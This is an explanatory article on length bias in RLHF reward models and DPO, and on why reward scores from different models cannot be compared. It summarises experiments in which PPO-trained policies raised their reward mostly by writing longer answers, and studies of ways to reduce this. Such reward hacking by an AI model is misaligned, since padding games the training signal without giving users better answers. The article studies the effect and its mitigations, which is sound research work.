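# Length bias in reward models and the comparability of reward scores

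## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of chat assistants build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The reward model learns from a large collection of such choices, and another language model, the policy, then learns to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

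Many reward models score longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing, so policies trained on them become wordy. Some recent reward models have the opposite bias. Scores from different reward models are also hard to compare, because a 5 from one need not mean the same thing as a 5 from another. Both problems arise from limits on what a set of choices can determine, which a little algebra makes clear.

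### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the answer that a judge preferred. The judge can be an ordinary human annotator, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also lists expert raters, AI feedback and programs that verify a result as sources of labels. Comparisons are practical because a rater who can't tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still easily pick the more accurate of two answers. Zhao points out that if every rejected answer is plainly bad, the model may learn coarse features such as format but little about subtle factual errors, while pairs of nearly identical answers produce noisy and expensive labels.

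An ordinary language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To turn one into a reward model, developers usually add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. They then train the model on the preference pairs, usually for one pass through the data, since more passes risk overfitting, as Lambert notes.

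What connects the number to the pairs is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

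The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, a gap of two gives 88% and a gap of four gives 98%. Training looks for the scores under which the judges' actual choices were most probable, which amounts to making the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

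If the model gives the chosen answer a score of 3 and the rejected answer a score of 1, the loss is 0.13. If the judge had picked the other answer, the loss would be 2.13. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected answer's, and the strength of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. The push is 0.12 for a pair that the model already orders correctly by two points, and 0.88 for a pair that it orders wrongly by two points. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs on which the model is wrong or undecided.

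### What the preference data leave open

Now take a trained reward model and add to all of its scores for a prompt some number $c(x)$, which may be different for every prompt. Call the new scores $r'$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
r'(x, y) &= r(x, y) + c(x), \\
r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r) &= r(x, y_c) + c(x) - r(x, y_r) - c(x) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r), \\
-\log \sigma\big(r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r)\big) &= -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).
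\end{aligned}
$$

The prompt offset $c(x)$ cancels out of the loss. Scores of 3 and 1 predict an 88% preference for the first answer, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Preference data, however plentiful or carefully judged, cannot be used to distinguish between two reward models that differ only in this offset. Zhao concludes that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt and that a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. Even with no error in training, a model may give 101 to a poor answer to one prompt and 3 to an excellent answer to another.

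The offset survives because judges nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. If they compared an answer to prompt A with an answer to prompt B, the score difference would contain $c(A) - c(B)$, which does not cancel. With enough such comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain free. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for comparisons of this kind and see no inherent advantage in keeping to a single prompt. But asking an annotator whether a recipe is better than a sonnet is an odd task, and same-prompt pairs remain the norm.

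The data support the size of the gap between two scores better than they support the offset, though less well than the formula suggests. A gap of two points means the model predicts that 88 in 100 judges would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Testing that prediction would take many judgements of the same pair, which reward-model datasets rarely contain. Sun and colleagues contrast the use of the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots with its use in reward modelling. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of competing chatbots, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in exactly one comparison, so $N$ answers come with only $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating every score separately would take on the order of $N \log N$. A reward model can work with so few comparisons only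 because it predicts scores from features of the text that many answers share.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same difficulty with fruit. If someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, the two choices don't show which preference is stronger. With ordinary preference pairs, a reward model's estimate of strength depends entirely on how it generalises from one comparison to another. The paper's method adds an indication of strength, such as how quickly the annotator decided. In experiments on artificial data with simulated response times, it matched a plain Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Real annotators hesitate for many reasons, so the saving may not carry over in full, but the result suggests that plain pairs leave out information a reward model could use.

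Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that every answer has a fixed value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between biases follow the same logistic distribution for all prompts and answers. If annotators disagree more about poems than about arithmetic, the same difference in quality will produce a smaller score gap on poems. The overall level of disagreement can also differ between training datasets, which gives the reward models trained on them different score scales.

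### Selecting, training and labelling with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. The policy itself doesn't change. Lambert remarks that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores within one prompt, so neither prompt offset nor score scale affects which answer is chosen.

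Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores stops being harmless when scores from several prompts are pooled. In rejection sampling, which is closely related to best-of-N, developers keep the high-scoring answers and train the policy further on them. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Developers could keep the best answer to each prompt or the five highest-scoring answers overall. The second method keeps two answers to the third prompt (0.9 and 0.7) and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores 0.6. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best answer to each prompt, but it puts all four answers to the fifth prompt, including the worst, in the overall top five.

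Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the policy's answers, is

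$$r(x, y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under the reference model. The average difference between the two logarithms is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and so the whole second term bears the name of KL penalty. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to where it started. A small one lets it chase the score, into regions where the reward model has seen few comparisons or none.

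Zhao proves that the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their scores are 3 and 1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as often at $\beta = 0.5$. Adding 100 to every answer's score doesn't change the policy, because the extra factor is the same for every answer to the prompt and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Under a KL penalty, two reward models that agree on every ordering can therefore produce different policies if one spaces its scores more widely. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, because its job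 is to pick out the good ones, but this holds for best-of-N and not under a KL penalty.

Real language models have too many possible answers to list, so developers approach the optimum step by step. The classic algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), raises the probability of answers that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that earned less. It clips each update to keep the policy from changing too much at once. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes the prompt offset. In its usual form, it also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the score scale and leaves only the relative spacing of the scores within the group.

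A reward model can also be used to label data before the policy is trained. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the developers mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the policy on these pairs, using a loss that replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with values computed from the policy's own answer probabilities. The pairs don't include the reward model's scores, but they still reflect its preferences, because the scores determined which answer was marked as chosen. Many developers now use a general language model as the labeller and give it written instructions for judging. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants, which include disregarding the length of the answers. A standard reward model takes no such instructions, so its treatment of length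 depends on the comparisons it was trained on.

Training no longer always needs a learned judge, because for mathematics and code, developers can often have a program compare the final result with a known solution or run the code against tests. No such checker exists for the tone of a letter or the usefulness of advice, so developers still use learned reward models there. According to Lambert, developers do most preference tuning, the stage that shapes how an assistant answers open-ended requests, with Bradley-Terry reward models. Lambert adds that even after a round of training with automatic checkers, developers can use a reward model for rejection sampling. General language models used as judges have not replaced reward models either, and Lambert reports that they tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests built for reward models.

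### Length bias

Length bias is a change in a reward model's score caused by an answer's length when its substance stays the same. It can be measured by padding an answer with restatements of its own points and scoring both versions. If the original gets 2.0 and the padded version 2.5, the model has a length bias of half a point toward longer answers on that answer. If the padded version gets 1.5, the bias is half a point toward shorter ones. Because both versions answer the same prompt, the offset cancels and the difference is meaningful, at least on that model's own scale. The definition applies whether or not people share the preference, so a reward model that accurately reproduces its annotators' preference for long answers also has a length bias.

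The condition about substance makes the bias hard to measure. A longer answer may be better because it contains more, such as a further step of the proof or an exception that the reader needs to know. When scores rise with length over a set of natural answers, the reason may be that the longer answers are better. Zhao gives a medical example in which the chosen answer is cautious and expresses uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. This pair fits the hypothesis that caveats are good and the hypothesis that long answers are good equally well. If most pairs in a dataset look like this one, a reward model can lower its loss by learning to favour either caveats or length.

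The harm a bias does depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N can only choose among the lengths that the policy already produces, while reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce new ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the padded answer's half-point advantage multiplies its odds against the original by about 148 under the optimal policy. The policy may then produce answers longer than any that the judges compared, where the reward model's scores are extrapolations.

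## Three PPO experiments in which length explained much of the reward gain

Some of the first language models to learn from human comparisons became wordier in training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and the models' summaries were longer than the human-written reference summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the best model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, about five points less than before. The researchers also asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so for 89% of the edits that made a summary longer, about the same rate as human judges. For edits that made a summary shorter, the reward model favoured the improved version only 66% of the time,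 compared with 76% for human judges.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a precaution against this. Labellers who compared a 100-token summary with a 200-token one had to imagine that each had a budget of exactly its own length, and then pick the one that used its budget better. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed for preference-training methods, answers averaged 278 characters before preference training, 570 with best-of-16 and 637 after PPO. (The paper writes "637 tokens", but its PPO answers could not exceed 300 tokens.)

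In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much of PPO's apparent improvement came from length. They cite the Reddit and AlpacaFarm work and OpenAI's WebGPT as earlier cases in which answers grew longer, and say that researchers had mostly dismissed the growth as an artefact of PPO. The study is dated, because it used small models from 2023 and the reward models of 2025 and 2026 treat length differently. But it traced the bias from the preference data through the reward model to the policy, and much later work builds on its findings.

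### The datasets and the training recipe

The first dataset, WebGPT, consists mostly of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, paid contractors to compare two answers to each question, a task that took about ten minutes. The contractors had to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported claims, then whether it answered the core question, then whether it offered additional helpful information, and usually last whether it contained irrelevant material. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time. Singhal and colleagues used the 19,600 comparisons that OpenAI released, in which answers average 169 tokens.

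Their second dataset, Stack, contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Of two answers to a question, the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. Singhal and colleagues took 100,000 pairs, whose answers average 236 tokens. The third dataset, RLCD, contains conversations with an assistant and has no human labels. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them under an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful, and the answer written under that instruction counted as rejected. The 40,000 pairs have short answers, averaging 45 tokens.

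For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and then a policy with PPO. All models derived from Llama-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model from 2023. The policies started from public versions already trained to follow instructions by imitating examples. PPO ran for 150 to 200 steps with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$. The researchers then collected answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset.

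Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers cut answers off at about 256 tokens, so almost every answer from the Stack policy reached the limit.

Two of the paper's WebGPT examples show why the value of extra length is hard to judge. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model listed muscle control, discomfort, the danger of falling, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that the reason was mostly choice and comfort. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The longer answer after PPO correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went through all the other options.

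### Reward gained at equal length

To separate the reward gained by writing more from the reward gained in other ways, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each bin. Write $n_b$ for the number of answers in bin $b$, counting both sets, and $\bar r_b$ for the average score in that bin. The non-length reward gain is

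$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b},$$

and dividing it by the total gain in average reward gives the share that PPO achieved without changing length.

Suppose a policy answers 100 prompts before and after PPO, and every answer falls into one of two bins, around 90 tokens or around 190. Before PPO, 80 answers are short and score 0 on average, while 20 are long and score 1. After PPO, 20 answers are short and score 0.1, while 80 are long and score 1.1. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each bin the gain is only 0.1, so the non-length share of the gain is 0.1/0.7, or 14%. The rest came from 60 answers moving from the short bin to the higher-scoring long bin.

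| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer. The paper's text says length explained 70% to 90% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, but its table shows only 2% unexplained by length for ordinary PPO on WebGPT, which implies 98%. The other three figures for these datasets, 73%, 81% and 85%, are within the stated range. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, partly because the starting model already wrote answers close to the length limit and so had little reward to gain from writing more. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

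The 2% is uncertain because, on WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, so few bins contained enough of both for a good comparison. The researchers therefore also ran PPO with $\beta = 0.12$, which kept the WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens and produced the 15% in the last row. Prompt offsets also complicate the comparison within bins. They cancel in the total gain, because the same 500 prompts appear before and after training, but a prompt whose answer grows moves to another bin, so the answers compared within a bin mostly belong to different prompts. The average scores reported elsewhere in the paper also imply somewhat different total gains (0.70, 0.69 and 1.10). These problems make the shares rough but don't cast doubt on the large difference between WebGPT and Stack.

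A low non-length share also doesn't prove that the extra words were worthless. The method compares answers within length bins, so if PPO had taught the policy to add a useful example to every answer, it would have attributed most of that gain to length. Deciding whether the longer answers were better requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score.

### A reward for length alone

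Singhal and colleagues next removed the learned reward model and ran PPO with a reward computed from the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\operatorname{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is $L$ tokens long, and falls evenly on either side. The researchers set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 100-token answer to a WebGPT question earns 0.64 and a 140-token answer earns 0.90, regardless of content. For comparison, the researchers also ran this training without a KL penalty, and separately, with no training, they had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest.

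The judge was AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator, a set of twelve prompted versions of OpenAI models that picks the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which this judge picked each method's answer over the starting model's, with average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
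| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than a token count. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

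The judge may also favour longer answers. *AlpacaFarm* reports that both its simulated annotators and its human crowdworkers preferred them. Its simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers only 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) also finds that plain win rates disproportionately favour longer answers, and attributes this to their containing more information. Some of the apparent improvement in the first two rows could therefore come from the judge's bias.

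On WebGPT and RLCD, though, the judge's preference for length can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers was longer than the average answer from PPO with the length reward, yet it won only about half of its comparisons with the starting model. PPO with the length reward must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition and rambling, which are improbable under the starting model, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. The weak results without the penalty on these two datasets fit this idea, although nobody tested it directly. On Stack, keeping the longest answer worked nearly as well as any training, so the judge's preference for length could account for most of the improvement.

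The experiment shows that a win rate of 58% or 63% is weak evidence of a good reward model, because Singhal and colleagues obtained nearly the same win rates with a reward that did not depend on the answer's wording.

### From a slight imbalance to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' scores followed length closely, even though the longer answer won in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. They sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between score and length among those eight, and averaged the result over prompts. This within-prompt correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Prompt offsets can't affect it, but they can distort a correlation pooled across prompts.

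WebGPT has the weakest length imbalance but the strongest correlation between reward and length. This is possible because a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. A reward model that learned nothing from the WebGPT pairs except to give the longer answer a bonus would need a bonus of only $\log(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23 points, to predict that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. Its scores would still have a correlation with length close to 1, because nothing else would affect them. A high correlation means that the model has learned little besides length. The real WebGPT reward model fits this description fairly well, since it picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of held-out pairs, only six points better than always choosing the longer one. The reward models for Stack and RLCD reached 70% and 80%, both well above the length rule.

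At $\beta = 0.04$, even a bonus of 0.23 points would multiply an answer's odds by about 300 under the optimal policy, though a run of 200 steps only moves the policy toward that optimum.

To find out why the reward models had learned so little else, the researchers trained them for five passes through the data and followed each training pair. They defined a model's confidence on a pair as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over every pass after the first. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, so the model gave the two answers almost equal scores even after several passes. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and calculated how often the chosen answer was the longer one. This proportion rose steadily with confidence. When the model confidently scored one answer higher, that answer was usually the longer one, whether it was the chosen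 or the rejected answer.

The Bradley-Terry loss may explain this. When two answers have equal scores, the loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.5. If one answer wins because of a better source and the next because of a clearer example, a small model may find no common feature in the two, and many such updates cancel. Contractors agree only 73% of the time, which adds updates in random directions. Length is easy to detect and differs in nearly every pair. In every thousand WebGPT pairs, about 557 raise the score of longer answers and 443 lower it, so a net increase accumulates over training.

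Singhal and colleagues attribute length bias mainly to a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the winner, but one of their tests suggests that these pairs are not the whole explanation. They retrained the reward models on roughly half of each dataset, keeping what they describe as the low-confidence pairs (their selection rule is ambiguous as written). If the easy pairs were solely responsible, the correlation between length and reward should have collapsed, but it fell only to 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD. On Stack it fell further, to 0.31, and accuracy dropped from 70% to 59.5%, no better than choosing the longer answer every time. Reward models apparently learn length bias from the harder pairs too, at least on two of the datasets.

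Reward model size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since a version built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was only slightly more accurate. The type of preference mattered more. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its within-prompt correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO with that model didn't lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so brevity was the easy feature to learn from this data. The researchers noticed that the policy's answers eventually became strange in other ways.

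### Length as a confounder

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in causal terms. In its diagram, some features of the prompt and answer determine how good the answer is. Length is a nuisance feature that correlates with them, either because they share a cause or because of how developers collected the data, for instance from annotators who tend to prefer longer text. A reward model can then predict many of the annotators' choices from length alone.

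A developer may overlook a reward model's reliance on length because a held-out test set usually comes from the same annotators and policies as the training data. Length predicts the preferred answer there too, so the model can reach high accuracy by relying on it. This shortcut fails once PPO changes the distribution of answers. The policy can then make answers longer without adding the quality that used to accompany length, and the reward model still scores them higher.

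Shen and colleagues call length a confounder, but they use the term loosely. Strictly, a confounder is an outside cause of two other things, while length is a property of the answer itself, and adding a caveat can make an answer both longer and better. Their diagram is also an assumption about how preference data arise. They don't test it separately from the fix they base on it, which is a second small model meant to absorb the effect of length.

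Three 7B-scale models trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset provide further evidence that answers grow. Ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34% for a policy based on Alpaca, 7% for one based on LLaMA and 2% for one based on BLOOMZ. The correlations between score and length were in the opposite order, at 0.18 for Alpaca, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.39 for BLOOMZ. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the mismatch suggests that such a correlation alone may not predict how far a policy's answers will grow. In a separate test on Reddit summaries, the average summary was more than four times as long without the KL penalty as with it (220 against 51), and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, fell from 58% to 42%.

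### Changing PPO and changing the data

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop the growth at several points in the pipeline. They made four changes to PPO itself:

- They tripled the KL penalty, to $\beta = 0.12$.
- They standardised the rewards, using running averages of the mean and standard deviation.
- They added a length term to the reward, $(1 - \operatorname{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$, where $N$ was the starting model's average length and $\sigma$ the typical spread of the rewards. An answer twice as long as $N$ lost one standard deviation.
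- They left long answers out of the updates, so that PPO could never reinforce them.

Three further changes concerned the reward model's training data. The first selected low-confidence pairs. The second, length balancing, discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. The third, random pairing, added 25% more pairs, each of which matched an answer to the prompt against a preferred answer from another prompt. These pairs teach the reward model that an answer should address the question.

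The table gives the average output length in tokens, followed by the percentage of prompts on which the simulated judge preferred the output to that of ordinary PPO. A percentage below 50% is a loss to ordinary PPO.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| No PPO (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
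| Standardised rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length term in the reward | training failed | training failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | training failed | training failed |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Length balancing | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

The changes to PPO slowed the growth in length, but answers always remained longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. Where training failed, the reward didn't rise at all, as one would expect if the policy gained reward mainly through length. On WebGPT, standardising the rewards and leaving out long answers each cut the average length by nearly half, and the judge still rated the results about as good as those of ordinary PPO.

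Balancing the data removed the reward model's correlation with length on both WebGPT (−0.13) and Stack (−0.09). On WebGPT, the model's accuracy at predicting preferences also fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had been relying mostly on length. On Stack, its accuracy was still 61.9%. The policy trained with the Stack model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the judge preferred them to the 257-token answers of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Any preference the judge had for longer answers would have worked against this result, so it is the study's best evidence that PPO can improve answers without lengthening them.

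On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing gives long and short answers equal numbers of wins, which removes the overall advantage of length but doesn't separate length from the features that come with it. For example, if the helpful answers in RLCD tend to contain more details, a reward model can learn to reward details and will still score most long answers higher.

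Random pairing was the only change that weakened the correlation with length on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without reducing accuracy. The Stack policy still wrote up to the length limit, and the RLCD policy's answers averaged 112 tokens, more than with ordinary PPO. A reward model that also scores relevance has one more source of variation in its scores, and this alone lowers their correlation with length. The reward for each additional word can stay the same, so PPO can still raise the score by making answers longer.

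## Length growth in direct preference optimisation

In the PPO experiments, a separate reward model scored the policy's answers, and the policy learned to exploit the model's bias towards longer answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, and the policy writes no answers during training. Policies trained with DPO can still become just as wordy, because the DPO loss contains its own reward.

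### The implicit reward

Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $Z(x)$ is the sum of these quantities over all possible answers, dividing by it gives the probabilities themselves:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

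$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term, which equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is the implicit reward. The second depends on the prompt alone, so it is a prompt offset and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. Nobody therefore needs to compute $Z(x)$, which would be impossible for a real language model. The result is the DPO loss:

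$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that dropping the offset has a drawback, because the policy can lower the loss while making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. In their example, the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.4 and answers B and C 0.3 each, and the only training pair prefers B to A. If A falls to 0.2 and B to 0.25, the loss improves, but C rises to 0.55 because the probabilities must sum to one, even though no judge saw C. The loss does not prevent such unseen answers from being longer than any in the dataset.

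### A sum over tokens

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens. The implicit reward is therefore a sum with one term per token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. Take a 50-token answer and a 200-token answer, and suppose that training has made every token in both about 2% more probable, so that each adds 0.02 to the sum. The sums are 1 and 4. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.1 and 0.4, which amounts to a predicted preference of 57% for the longer answer. To draw level, the short answer would need 0.08 per token, four times as much as the long one.

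*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) is one of several papers that describe this as a tendency to favour long answers, and it says that the implicit reward tends to grow with length. The arithmetic alone does not favour long answers. If every token had become 2% less probable, the rewards would be −0.1 and −0.4, and the short answer would have the higher reward. Tokens also contribute very unequally. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues found that most tokens' log ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, while the lowest in an answer was often near −10, which is enough to cancel 500 tokens at 0.02.

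The preference data determine whether answers grow longer or shorter. If training raises every token's log ratio by the same small amount, the gap between the summed log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers changes in proportion to their difference in length. This helps on pairs where the longer answer won and hurts on the others, so it helps on balance when longer answers win more often.

### Answers twice as long as the training data

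Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations and the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. For each dataset, they trained the model by imitation and then with DPO, at $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts.

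Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The DPO policies' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were well outside the range of lengths in the training data. Answers were longer at smaller values of $\beta$.

In one of the paper's examples, a user who needs to move couches asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul van. The model trained by imitation answers "No." The DPO model writes a paragraph that suggests buying a driver's manual on Amazon and ends with a remark about plastic packaging.

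Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge the policy for each token. They subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the KL-penalised objective and repeat the derivation, which gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\right).$$

The new term discourages length, despite its plus sign. It already accounts for part of the preference for a longer answer, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and plain DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a 200-token answer that beat a 50-token one adds 1.5 inside the brackets, which lowers the weight to 0.18. If the 50-token answer had won, the weight would be 0.82.

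With this term, answers stayed much closer in length to those of the model trained by imitation, though they still grew a little. In the U-Haul example, the answer shrank to two sentences about needing a licence and 2.5 years of driving experience. Penalising length does not make answers more accurate, and the experience requirement looks invented. GPT-4, the judge in these experiments, still preferred this answer to the one in the dataset.

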